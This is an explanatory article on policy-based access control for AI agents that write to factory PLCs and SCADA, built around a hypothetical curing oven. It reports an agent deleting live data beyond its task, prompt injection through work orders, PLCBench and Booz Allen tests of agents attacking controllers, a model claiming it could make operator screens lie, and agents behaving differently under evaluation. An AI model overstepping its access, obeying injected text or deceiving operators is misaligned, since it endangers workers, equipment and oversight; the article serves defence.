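# Policy-based access control for AI agents that write to PLC and SCADA systems on factory floors

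## Controllers, supervisory systems, agents and policy engines

Policy-based access control for industrial AI agents uses written rules, and software that applies them, to control what an AI agent can do to equipment. This equipment is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. On a factory floor, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the controlling. They are industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set outputs. People monitor and command many PLCs at once through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. An agent is software that uses an AI model, here a language model, to choose actions and carry them out through tools. Some of these tools now change values in controllers as well as read them, which can open a valve or light a burner.

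### The example oven

A hypothetical curing oven is 20 m long, and a belt carries coated parts through it at 2.0 m/min, so each part is heated for ten minutes. The oven runs at 180.0 °C, which its PLC stores in tenths of a degree as the integer 1800, so confusing the units would make a value wrong by a factor of ten. Protective equipment independent of the PLC shuts off the burner at 220 °C. Underbaked and overbaked parts are scrapped, and the plant uses an agent to make small adjustments to temperature and belt speed to reduce scrap.

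Engineers call a named value in a controller or SCADA system a tag, and a tag that holds a target value a setpoint. These are the oven's:

| Tag | What it holds | In normal running |
|---|---|---|
| Measured temperature | The sensor's reading, in tenths of a degree | about 1800 |
| Temperature setpoint | The temperature the PLC tries to reach | 1800 |
| Belt speed setpoint | The speed the PLC tries to hold | 2.0 m/min |
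| Line mode | Whether the line runs automatically or by hand | automatic |
| Burner start | The command that lights the burner | off, except at start-up |
| Trip limit | The temperature at which the protective equipment cuts the burner | 220 °C |
| Controller program | The logic that the PLC runs | the same from day to day |

The last row is not strictly a tag, but the table includes it because a write could change it too. A write is any request that changes a tag, a mode, a program or a configuration. The agent's job requires it to change only two of the seven rows, the setpoints. Whether the agent can reach the other five depends on how the plant connects it.

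### The scan cycle

A PLC works in a loop called the scan cycle: read the inputs, run the program, set the outputs, start again. Two details in *PLCBench*, a test of whether language-model agents can misuse real PLCs (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), matter for writes: the program uses stored values and operator settings as well as sensor readings, and the physical process then responds and supplies the readings for the next scan. At the oven, the program compares the measured temperature with the setpoint and adjusts the burner valve slightly.

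NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a closed loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). It also notes that loops can be nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another. The oven's agent would act as a slow outer loop, changing the setpoint while the much faster PLC adjusts the valve.

Real controllers depart from the textbook order in ways that affect a write. Siemens' *S7-1200 G2 Programmable Logic Controller* (2025), the manual for one PLC family, describes a controller that first sends out the output values it already holds, then copies the inputs into memory, and then runs the program. The controller handles communications during any part of the scan, so a new value can arrive while the program is partway through. ABB's help pages warn that an outside client's write can overwrite a variable mid-cycle, and they describe a setting that synchronizes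 such writes with the cycle. Without this kind of synchronization, a program could start a cycle with the old setpoint and finish it with the new one.

### SCADA and the levels of a plant

According to NIST, a SCADA system collects readings from many sites, displays them to an operator, raises alarms, and sends commands back to the sites. In one of the guide's examples, a control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints as needed. NIST's description mostly concerns pipelines, power grids and railways, but factories use the same kind of software for the screens operators use to run a line. SCADA also gives an agent a second way to write to a PLC, since a write to a SCADA tag can become a write to the PLC tag behind it.

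Engineers use the Purdue model to sort all this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies. The right-hand column applies the model to the oven.

| Level | Typical equipment | At the oven |
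|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, burner valve, belt motor |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs | The oven's PLC |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | The line's operator screen |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Scrap counts, temperature history |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business | Business IT systems | Orders, planning, email |

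According to CISA, language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while the AI at Levels 0 to 3 is mostly an older, predictive kind. NIST recommends that firewalls allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot connect directly to Levels 2, 1 or 0.

An agent that trims an oven fits badly with both. Its model probably runs at the top of the table, or outside the plant altogether, while its writes take effect at the bottom. Under NIST's rule, the request cannot go straight down, so a program in between has to receive it and pass it on. CISA does not forbid this arrangement, but it advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

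### From a tool call to the burner valve

The program in between is usually a tool server, which offers industrial operations to an agent as callable tools. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a formal description of its arguments. The model can then call a tool without a person choosing it first.

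Suppose the agent wants 182.0 °C.

1. The model looks at recent scrap figures and temperatures and produces a call to a tool, say `set_oven_temperature`.
2. The client, which is the program that connects the model to its tools, sends the call to the tool server as structured text. Without its metadata the message is short:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "set_oven_temperature",
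            "arguments": {"celsius": 182.0}}}
```

3. The tool server checks the argument, multiplies it by ten to get 1820, and looks up where this PLC keeps its temperature setpoint. That may be a name on one make of PLC and a numbered register on another. The server then sends a write in an industrial protocol such as Modbus or OPC UA.
4. The PLC stores 1820 in the setpoint tag and replies that the write succeeded.
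5. On its next scan the program finds the measured 1800 below the setpoint of 1820 and computes a wider opening for the burner valve. The output changes and the valve, the actuator in this loop, moves.
6. The oven warms, and the measured temperature climbs.

The agent gets its success message after step 4.

Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, an explainer by a working controls engineer, estimates that the control loop takes under 10 milliseconds and that the MCP layer will add 10 to 100 milliseconds. The article gives no measurements to support these estimates, but they imply that a PLC can finish several scans while one request is in transit. That delay is acceptable for adjusting a setpoint but far too long for controlling a valve directly.

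A careless design can cause damage at step 3. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP tool servers for three industrial protocols, with a switch that turns writes off and a range check on each number. The Modbus server rejects anything outside 0 to 65535, the range of an unsigned 16-bit integer. This usefully catches numbers that do not fit the register, but it does not check whether a value makes sense for the oven, where 65535 would mean 6553.5 °C. All 480 normal test runs succeeded, though they used fixed scripts instead of a language model and simulated devices instead of a plant. They therefore show that the translation step works, but not how a plant would respond.

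MCP itself supplies no rules for the oven. The specification obliges servers to validate inputs, implement access controls and limit how often clients call tools, and leaves the content of those controls to whoever builds the server. It recommends, without requiring, that a person always be able to deny a call. A few other features of the protocol bear on any check:

- Each request now travels on its own, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it announced the July version, and carries the client's name and version with it. A check that depends on earlier requests, such as a limit on total change per hour, has to keep its own record. The client supplies that name itself, so it proves nothing about who is asking.
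- Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post from March, described clients using the labels to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. The specification tells clients to distrust them unless they trust the server. A label does not stop a tool from writing.
- When a server rejects a value as out of range, the specification has it return the reason in a form the model can use to correct itself and retry. A refusal may therefore bring a second attempt with a different number.

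A tool server constrains an agent only if the agent has no other route to the controller. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had a command line, Python and public protocol libraries, and they composed their own native requests to the PLCs. Control Design's claim that an AI cannot communicate with a machine without the MCP layer is therefore too strong.

### Accepted writes that change nothing

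A PLC can accept a write that has no effect on the oven. *Forcing and Writing Variables Values*, documentation from the PLC maker Beckhoff, distinguishes writing from forcing. Writing sets a variable once, and the program can overwrite it at any time. Forcing sets it again in every cycle until a user cancels it. If the oven's program copies its temperature setpoint from a stored recipe at the start of each scan, the agent's write of 1820 lasts only milliseconds before the next scan restores 1800. A write to the measured temperature would also be lost, because the next sensor reading replaces it.

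Zhou and colleagues name two other ways for a valid write to come to nothing. The value may have no role in the process, like the setpoint of a recipe that the line is not running, or it may be too weak to hold the process in a new condition. In their tests, agents playing attackers tried to push simulated processes, run by real PLCs, into a lasting harmful state. In 62 of 240 attempts the agent wrote to a value that the control loop really used and still failed to sustain the state it was after; 75 attempts succeeded. (Failing to sustain harm is a demanding definition of failure. Some of those 62 may well have disturbed the process for a while.)

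Their agents are instructed that reading a tag back can confirm the write, but only feedback from the process can show a physical effect. This rule applies equally to honest agents. For the oven, that feedback is the temperature measured some minutes later. An agent that takes the success message as proof will misjudge its results. It may raise the setpoint again because the first change seemed to do too little, when in fact the recipe had overwritten it.

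A short-lived write can still cause harm. Programs commonly latch a start command, so the machine keeps running after the command has been true for a single scan. A write to burner start that lasts a few milliseconds could be enough to start the burner.

### Roles, attributes and the gate

Access control determines who may do what to which resource. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, then assigns roles to people or programs. For example, an operator may change setpoints, and a maintenance engineer may also change the line mode. This is simple to write and audit. Its weakness for agents is that it doesn't check the value being written, so an agent whose role permits writing the temperature setpoint can set it to either 182.0 °C or 650.0 °C.

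Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about it and its surroundings, such as who is asking, which tag and value are involved, and what the line is doing at that moment. It can permit a write of 182.0 and refuse one of 650.0, or permit a change in automatic mode and refuse the same change while someone runs the line by hand. Every decision therefore depends on data, and if the line mode reading is a minute old, the rule can give the wrong answer even when it works as its author intended. The two methods are easy to combine, for example by using a role to limit the agent to two setpoints and attributes to govern each write to them.

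Both work best under default deny, which refuses any write that no rule expressly permits. The oven's rules then don't need to mention burner start, the trip limit or the controller program to block writes to them. A list of forbidden writes permits everything not on it, so a new tag is unprotected if the engineer who adds it forgets to update the list.

The policy engine evaluates a request against the rules and returns permit, refuse or ask for approval. Every agent write must pass through a gate, which forwards the write or holds it back based on that result. Security engineers call the policy engine the policy decision point and the gate the policy enforcement point.

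NIST's account of an electronic door lock shows the same split. A reader scans a badge, a server that stores everyone's privileges approves or denies it, and a control panel at the door sends the unlock command only on approval. The server relies on the panel to keep the door locked, and the panel has no list of who may enter. Because the parts are separate, a plant can change its rules in one place without rewiring any doors. The system also logs every attempt, including failed ones.

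When a policy engine refuses a write to an oven's controller, the oven keeps running at its last accepted setpoint with ten minutes' worth of parts inside. This is usually what the plant would want, unless that setpoint was the mistake.

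## What goes wrong when an agent can write freely

Suppose the plant connects the oven's agent to the PLC with no gate in between. The tool server forwards every well-formed call, and the PLC stores any value that fits the tag. The agent could get a tag, a unit or a scale wrong. It could follow instructions hidden in the data it reads, or go beyond its task to finish it. An outsider could also take over its access.

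In each case the PLC receives the same kind of message, an address and a value. The harm depends on which value changed, by how much, and what the production line was doing at the time.

| What changes | A wrong write | Likely result at the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint | 205.0 °C instead of 180.0 °C | Overbaked parts, and no trip, because 205 is below 220 |
| Belt speed setpoint | 4.0 m/min instead of 2.0 m/min | Five minutes of heat instead of ten, so underbaked parts |
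| Line mode | Manual in the middle of a run | The belt may stop with parts in the heat, causing scrap and downtime |
| Burner start | On, while a worker is cleaning the oven | Burns or worse |
| Trip limit | 300 °C instead of 220 °C | Nothing at once, but the next overheating can damage the oven |
| Controller program | A faulty version | Downtime at least, and possibly any of the above |

A wrong temperature write can create a lot of scrap. If an inspector finds the fault half an hour later, 60 m of belt has already carried suspect parts out of the oven and another 20 m is still inside. The plant may have to throw away good parts as well. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that a factory with untrustworthy temperature records can't show a customer which parts it made correctly, even if every machine is intact.

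The burner start is the write most likely to injure someone directly. Plants protect a worker inside a machine with a lockout, in which the worker padlocks the energy supply off and keeps the key. This protects against mistakes by an agent as well as by a colleague, provided the worker does it even for a five-minute job.

An agent can disable the controller itself. In TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, researchers at the security firm Forescout describe an AI-assisted experiment that left a real PLC unusable.

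### Honest mistakes

A second oven beside the first could be curing a thinner coating at 165.0 °C. The agent works out a sensible setpoint for the second oven but writes it to the first. The value is ordinary, the tag is a temperature setpoint, and the PLC accepts the write. The first oven cools by 15 °C and underbakes whatever is on the belt until an inspector notices. A unit or scale error is easier to catch because it tends to produce a temperature that no oven runs at.

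An agent can also pick the right tag and unit and still do harm because its data are wrong. The Swedish research institute RISE tested agents on a simulated timber kiln, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. The agents monitored the kiln, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault and no alarm went off. The simulated timber suffered damage despite the preset limits.

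The same fault at the oven would be hard to spot. Say the temperature sensor drifts until it reads 6 °C low. The PLC keeps the reading at 180.0 °C, so the oven runs at 186 °C and scrap goes up. If the agent's scrap figure counts overbaked and underbaked parts together, raising the setpoint looks as reasonable as lowering it. If the agent tries 182.0 °C, the oven goes to 188 °C, but every number in the log still looks normal.

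RISE is working on a partial remedy that labels each reading with what it measures, where the sensor sits, its unit, and which values are plausible. Fifty degrees is normal in a timber kiln but can mean a serious fault in a cooling system, so an agent can't interpret the number alone. These labels should help an agent that has confused two ovens. They look less useful against slow sensor drift, since the readings can stay within the plausible range for a long time.

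There appears to be no public account of an authorized agent harming a real production line. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because language models have mostly worked far from the controllers, as CISA observed, and plants have little reason to publicize a bad batch. For now, the evidence on accidental harm comes from simulation and from reasoning about how the equipment works.

### Instructions hidden in plant data

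Security specialists call this prompt injection. *MCP06:2025* (2025), a page published by the software-security foundation OWASP, defines it as untrusted content containing hidden instructions that influence an agent's behaviour. The agent's software merges retrieved text with its standing instructions before it calls the model. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing reliably separates instructions from data.

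The oven's agent might read work orders, shift notes, alarm messages and the coating supplier's data sheets to find out why scrap has risen. Suppose a work order contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to run the oven at 210.0 °C. If the agent complies, the protective equipment will not trip, because 210 °C is below the trip limit, and the oven will overbake parts until the setpoint is changed.

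Many people without a PLC login, including contractors, can edit a work order. Once the plant connects the agent, each of them has an indirect way to write to the oven. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet (2025) used a mock-up of Siemens' WinCC SCADA software to show that hidden instructions could make an agent act on the system without its user intending it.

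This failure can happen without an attacker. A shift note from last winter that reads "run at 195 for the thick parts" was a genuine instruction to a person about a product the line may no longer make. An agent that finds the note while looking for causes of underbaking could apply it today and overbake the parts just as badly.

### Agents that go beyond their task

Instructing the oven's agent to change only the two setpoints may not stop it from changing anything else. PocketOS, a US company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms, had given its coding agent explicit safety rules. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it took nine seconds to delete a storage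 volume that held the company's live data. The latest backups were on the same volume, and the newest recoverable copy was three months old, so car rental firms lost the reservations that customers had made since then.

The agent could do this because it had come across an access token. The token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions across the cloud provider's systems, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains. The provider's interface required no confirmation. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had violated. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause, but the list does suggest that the problem wasn't a missing rule.

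This incident happened at a software company and involved no factory equipment. The account comes largely from the founder, Jer Crane, who blames his suppliers. We can't tell from one incident how often agents do such things, but it is enough to show that written instructions alone don't limit what an agent can do. The token's permissions set the limit on the damage, and they were far too broad.

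An agent could also disrupt production while making the two-degree oven adjustment that the plant authorized. If the stored recipe keeps overwriting the agent's 182.0 °C setting and the agent's credentials also reach the recipe store, it could change the recipe itself. Every line that loads the recipe would then run hotter, including lines the agent knows nothing about, and several would produce scrap. If the credentials reach the PLC's program, the agent could remove the step that copies the recipe, but on some controllers loading a changed program stops the machine.

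### How far an outsider gets

An outsider who takes over the agent, or steals its tool server's credentials, can use a working connection to the control system to cause harm. Zhou and colleagues used PLCBench to measure how far an agent gets when it has a harmful goal.

The study paired four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, with four simulated processes: a single tank, a heated process, a combined mixing and evaporation process, and four linked tanks. A computer calculated how each process would respond and fed sensor values back to the PLC. Five AI models tried each of the 16 pairings three times, for a total of 240 attempts.

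Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, limited process readings, and a harmful objective, such as holding the temperature above 130 °C for 30 seconds. It did not receive the protocol, the tag map or the PLC's program. It had one hour and 100 actions. The attempt was scored by fixed rules applied to records of the network, the PLC and the process, and the agent's own claims of success did not count.

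| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Obtained a valid read | 142 |
| Made a write that the PLC accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Held an abnormal condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Only five attempts got a valid read but never made a write that mattered to the process. Zhou and colleagues had made the controllers writable on purpose, so this result applies only to plants that don't protect their tags.

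Most of the early failures occurred because the agents had trouble communicating with particular PLCs. Agents obtained a valid read in all 60 attempts on the Siemens controller and in 58 on the Schneider, but in only 12 each on the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four makers' interfaces with one common protocol on a software PLC, all 60 attempts reached a value that the control loop uses, and 30 sustained the harmful condition.

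A tool server is built to remove that difficulty, so an outsider who took over the oven's ungated agent would start beyond the point where 98 of the 240 attempts ended.

GPT 5.5 sustained the harmful condition in 38 of its 48 attempts, while the other four models each did so in 5 to 15. Even GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three repetitions for only 9 of the 16 pairings. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failed attempts, so a low score can reflect refusals as well as inability.

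The 31% overall success rate does not estimate the risk from the oven's own agent, because the test agents were instructed to cause harm. The processes were also simplified simulations, each with a single controller and no operator to step in. The experiment did not test any defences or measure damage to equipment.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, used a more realistic setting, an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitates a factory. It has hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight objectives. The operators gave them the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. One run went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test,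 a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

The results came out on 6 October 2026, and Booz Allen declined to name the two models it used, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so the test measured how quickly models can find and prepare a harmful action more than whether they would carry one out on their own. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the environment, and Eurasia Review rightly asks for independent replication before anyone generalizes from the results.

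In the laboratory, a single SCADA gateway held live, authenticated connections to fourteen devices, including every PLC that the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could reach all fourteen without logging in to any of them. If a plant connected its agent's tool server to every PLC on the floor, an outsider who took control of that server would have the same access, although the oven's agent needs only one PLC.

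The model also wrote that it could send commands and "make the operator screens lie." It inferred this from the access it had, and the test did not show that this would fool a working operator. Still, a plant can't count on the operator noticing a wrong oven temperature if the same access lets an agent alter both the oven and the display.

### Reading as preparation for writing

Read access may help a hostile agent do damage, although plants often treat it as harmless and for an honest agent it mostly is. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the attempts with richer readings from the process, including intermediate physical values and the state of the control loop. The extra information made no difference to whether agents could find the PLC or read from it, but it was associated with much more success in sustaining harm after a write that mattered. Of the attempts that reached such a write,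 57 of 89 sustained the harmful condition with the richer readings, compared with 38 of 86 without them.

The detailed view helped an agent judge what its last write had done and choose a better one. Detailed readings help an honest agent adjusting the oven in the same way, so withholding them would make its job harder.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), released in August by the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies, describes a current campaign in which attackers look for poorly protected Siemens PLCs in the United States. The attackers use AI to create scripts that pass for legitimate monitoring tools but can write as well as read. The agencies judge that the attackers are using read access to understand their targets and prepare for later writes that would disrupt them.

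The agencies warn of possible lost production and poor product quality, damage to equipment forced outside its design limits, and injury to people if an attacker manipulates interlocks or emergency shutdowns. In the campaign they describe, human attackers carry out reconnaissance and practice, using AI to write code. The agencies do not describe an agent choosing its own writes. Manufacturing and food production are among the most targeted sectors. The targeted models include the S7-300 family, on which all 60 PLCBench attempts obtained a valid read.

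The intrusion that the security firm Dragos reported in May 2026 also stopped at the preparatory stage. According to Help Net Security, commercial AI mapped the networks of several Mexican government organizations and identified a water-management interface as a route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

An authorized agent makes such reconnaissance harder to notice. NSA and its partners advise plants to look for connections that resemble scripts more than human operators, activity outside working hours, and unusual patterns of reading. The oven's agent would produce all three every night as part of its job. Unless the plant can distinguish the agent's traffic from other traffic, it has to either ignore some of these warning signs or continually investigate its own agent.

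### Valid commands and damaged equipment

A few wrong commands can destroy machinery. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), an intruder who attacked an Israeli food producer switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The replacements did not match the originals, so engineers had to rework the whole system and recharge it with gas, which took most of a week. The intruder had also changed the central controller's credentials and locked the operators out.

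The account draws on Profero, the security firm that handled the response, and on a quarterly survey by Kaspersky's industrial security team. Profero attributes the campaign to an Iranian state-directed persona. The survey covers roughly forty incidents, including this one, and only a handful of them reached machinery.

Each command at the food plant was one a refrigeration engineer might properly give. Engineers do put valves in manual, and valves are built to open fully. Checking each value by itself would have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from combining open valves with compressors that could not withstand liquid.

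Two of the PLCBench processes had the same weakness:

- In the heated process, protective logic forced cooling above 135 °C, but the harmful condition began at 130 °C. Of the 36 attempts that wrote to a value the control loop uses, 20 held the temperature above 130 °C for 30 seconds. (Some of them may have set off the protection at another moment.)
- In the mixing and evaporation process, the logic responded to a high level by changing the flows in and out, and left the heater as it was. Of 34 such attempts, 19 held both a high level and a high temperature.

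The oven has a much wider gap than the heated process did. It normally runs at 180 °C and trips at 220 °C. The protective equipment does nothing in the 40 degrees between, because it is designed to protect the oven and the people near it, not the parts.

Controls close to the equipment sometimes worked in Booz Allen's laboratory. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked the remote start of a motor. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. But the models often switched methods or found another route, so a plant can't rely on any one of these measures for long.

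Help Net Security argues that what attackers usually lack is engineering knowledge. Sending a write to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which valve positions will wreck a compressor takes training in refrigeration. The PLCBench results suggest that this lack of knowledge is becoming less of a barrier, since capable agents worked out part of what they needed by changing values and watching the process respond.

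An honest agent can have write access but lack the refrigeration engineering knowledge to use it safely. It might open a valve to cool a storeroom and unintentionally flood a compressor.

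## Deciding how much authority the agent gets

A policy engine can only apply decisions that people at the plant have already made. The main decision is how much authority the agent gets over each thing it can reach. To decide this, the plant can list everything the agent could reach, rate each item by the harm a write could do, and assign the agent a level of authority over that item.

### Five levels

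| Level | What the agent may do | Who changes the value |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | See the value | People or the PLC, without the agent |
| Propose | Recommend a value to a person | The person, with their own login |
| Write within limits | Change the value inside written limits | The agent |
| Write with approval | Prepare an exact write for a person to approve | The agent, after the person agrees |
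| Never | See the value at most, even if someone on shift would approve a change | People, through the plant's change procedure |

Each level applies to a range of a tag's values, so one tag can have more than one level. The plant might let the agent move the temperature setpoint a few degrees by itself, require approval for larger changes up to a limit, and refuse anything beyond that limit.

Under both "propose" and "write with approval", a person decides whether to change a value, but the two levels differ in how the value reaches the PLC. When the agent proposes 182.0 °C, an operator types the number in and could enter 128.0 by mistake. When the operator approves a write, the PLC receives exactly the number on the screen. But writing with approval requires a working connection from the agent to the PLC. An agent that can only propose doesn't need that connection, so an outsider who takes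 it over still has to persuade an operator to enter a value.

"Never" differs from "read only" because it rules out exceptions. A supervisor might raise a read-only tag to "propose" if the agent's job changes, but nobody on shift can change the trip limit's "never" setting, however persuasive the agent's reasons seem.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The list should cover everything the agent could reach, which is usually more than its tools offer. For example, PocketOS's agent deleted live data with a token it had come across. The plant can start with the tags in its PLC and SCADA software and mark those the agent could write to using the tool server's credentials or any others on the same computer. It can then add commands that aren't tags, such as stopping the PLC, loading a program or silencing an alarm.

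Engineers should build the list from project files or by passively watching network traffic. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that active scanning can knock older devices offline.

The recipe store, the policy engine's own rules, and the logs are easy to forget. An agent that can edit the rules can give itself any level of authority. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs.

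A production line can have thousands of tags, but the plant doesn't have to rate them all, because under default deny the agent can't write to any tag until someone allows it. The plant can concentrate on the tags the agent needs for its job and those where a bad write could hurt someone. A full list of tags is still useful because it shows what a stolen credential would expose.

### Rating each item

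Each item gets three ratings.

- **Worst physical result.** Assume the worst value the tag accepts, at the worst moment. The worst value isn't always the largest. A setpoint of 6553.5 °C would drive the oven to its trip at 220 °C, and the stopped burner would alert everyone. A setpoint of 215.0 °C would not trip anything, so it could go on spoiling parts until an inspector noticed.
- **Reversibility.** Almost any tag can go back to its old value with one more write. What counts is whether the plant can undo the physical effect. The oven returns to 180.0 °C, but an overbaked part stays overbaked.
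- **Time to intervene.** Compare how soon the harm begins with how soon someone would notice and act. Overbaking starts within minutes, but the inspector may need half an hour, so the plant can't rely on intervention to save those parts.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a slightly different set of criteria: potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is standard in risk assessment, but it is hard to estimate for an agent because there is almost no record of agents running production equipment, and an outsider who takes one over will deliberately choose the most harmful write. A plant can, however, measure how long it takes to intervene. Likelihood can still help the plant decide which items to deal with first.

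The ratings lead to a level as follows:

1. If a write could injure someone, or weaken the equipment that prevents injury, choose "never". Consider approval only where the approver can check the conditions at the machine.
2. If a write could change the rules or logic that restrain the agent, choose "never".
3. If the agent's job doesn't require it to change the item, choose "read only" or "propose".
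4. For the remaining items, find limits within which the plant could afford the worst result. Inside them, choose "write within limits".
5. Outside those limits, require approval for values that a person might have good reason to use, and refuse the rest.

Operators, process engineers and the people responsible for safety should decide together how much authority the agent gets, since each group knows about different failures. The agent shouldn't take part in the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators determine when an action needs approval.

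### The oven's levels

| Item | Worst physical result | What the plant can undo | Time to intervene | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured temperature | A forced false reading makes the PLC overheat the oven until it trips | The reading, but not the spoiled parts | Minutes | Read only |
| Temperature setpoint | Half an hour of overbaked parts | The setpoint, but not the parts | Minutes, with half an hour needed to notice | Write within limits |
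| Belt speed setpoint | Half an hour of underbaked parts | The speed, but not the parts | Minutes, with half an hour needed to notice | Write within limits |
| Line mode | The belt stops with 20 m of parts in the heat | The mode, but not the parts | A few minutes | Propose |
| Burner start | A burned worker | Nothing that matters | Seconds | Never |
| Trip limit | A damaged oven at the next overheating | The limit, if someone notices | Unknown, because nothing happens at first | Never |
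| Controller program | Any of the above | The program, from a backup | Seconds to weeks | Never |

Suppose scrap at the oven rises gradually as the temperature moves away from 180 °C. The process engineer decides that the plant could tolerate the scrap from half an hour at any temperature from 175.0 to 185.0 °C, so the agent may write values in that range without approval. Values outside that range but still from 170.0 to 190.0 °C need approval, because an unusual batch might need them. The gate rejects everything else. For the belt, the engineer allows 1.9 to 2.1 m/min, which keeps each part in the oven for 9.5 to 10.5 minutes.

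These limits depend on accurate instruments. If the temperature sensor reads 6 °C low, a permitted setpoint of 185.0 °C produces a real temperature of 191 °C. The engineer should also work out the cost of that case, and of running both setpoints at values that are each within limits but riskier together. At 185.0 °C and 1.9 m/min, for example, parts get hotter and stay hot for longer. If the plant couldn't afford half an hour at those settings, it should narrow the limits.

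Line mode stays at "propose" because the agent's job doesn't require changing it, and an operator at the panel can switch it easily and see whether the belt is full. The recipe store is also at "propose" because other lines load recipes from it. The policy engine's rules and the logs are at "never".

The plant can wait to grant "write within limits." The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding their access and autonomy when evaluations support doing so and reducing both after failures. In a July notice on AI in cyber security, the Directorate (2026) again advised organizations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. The plant could limit the oven's agent to proposing setpoints for the first month and record which proposals operators reject and why.

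A month of good performance is useful evidence about the agent's ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about what it would do after reading a malicious work order. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the limits should be tight enough to contain an agent that stops behaving well.

### Burner start, trip limit and controller program

Approving a burner start from a screen is risky because the operator can't see whether a colleague is inside the oven. A start command can latch in a single scan, so there may be only seconds between a mistaken approval and a flame. The approver would have to check the oven in person first, and someone standing there can press the start button without an agent. A plant that lights forty ovens every morning might still benefit from an agent that prepares the sequence. The highest sensible level of authority would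 then be approval by a person at each oven, with the interlocks still in force.

The trip limit, by contrast, is dangerous because a mistake in it would go unnoticed until the oven overheated, when it would be too late to intervene. If the agent raised the limit from 220 to 300 °C, production would continue as before, perhaps with fewer stoppages, so a trial run would make the change look like an improvement.

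How hot an oven may get before protective equipment acts is a safety decision. The plant should refuse any write by the agent that would change this limit, even if an approver might agree to it for what looks like a good reason, such as a run of trips with no obvious cause. The plant should also leave the agent no network route to the protective equipment. CISA's zero-trust guide gives separating control systems from safety systems as an example of fine-grained network segmentation.

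An agent that can change the controller program can remove the range checks and interlocks it contains. One operator's approval can't replace the review that such a change needs. CISA and its co-authors describe a formal process with engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, followed by management authorization, and a full backup before and after the change.

Setting control logic changes to "never" is stricter than the 2025 principles from CISA and its partners, which allow for AI that actively updates control logic and recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points where a person can step in. Some plants may have the staff to do that well. At the oven, letting the agent update the logic directly adds little, because it can draft changes in an offline copy for an engineer to test and load.

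### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 principles are the closest thing to official guidance on this subject. CISA and its partners wrote them for operators of critical infrastructure, but any plant can apply them. They warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models may be unreliable and can fabricate plausible information. Safety here means physical safety, so changing the trip limit is a safety decision, but moving the setpoint from 180.0 to 182.0 °C is not, provided the independent trip still works.

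Their advice is to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. An agent that writes within narrow limits can be consistent with this advice, since it doesn't prohibit active control. Such an agent fits less well with their preference for pushing data out of the plant network to the AI, with no standing connection back in. An agent that only proposes changes can work from exported data, but one that writes needs some inbound path, however well the plant guards it.

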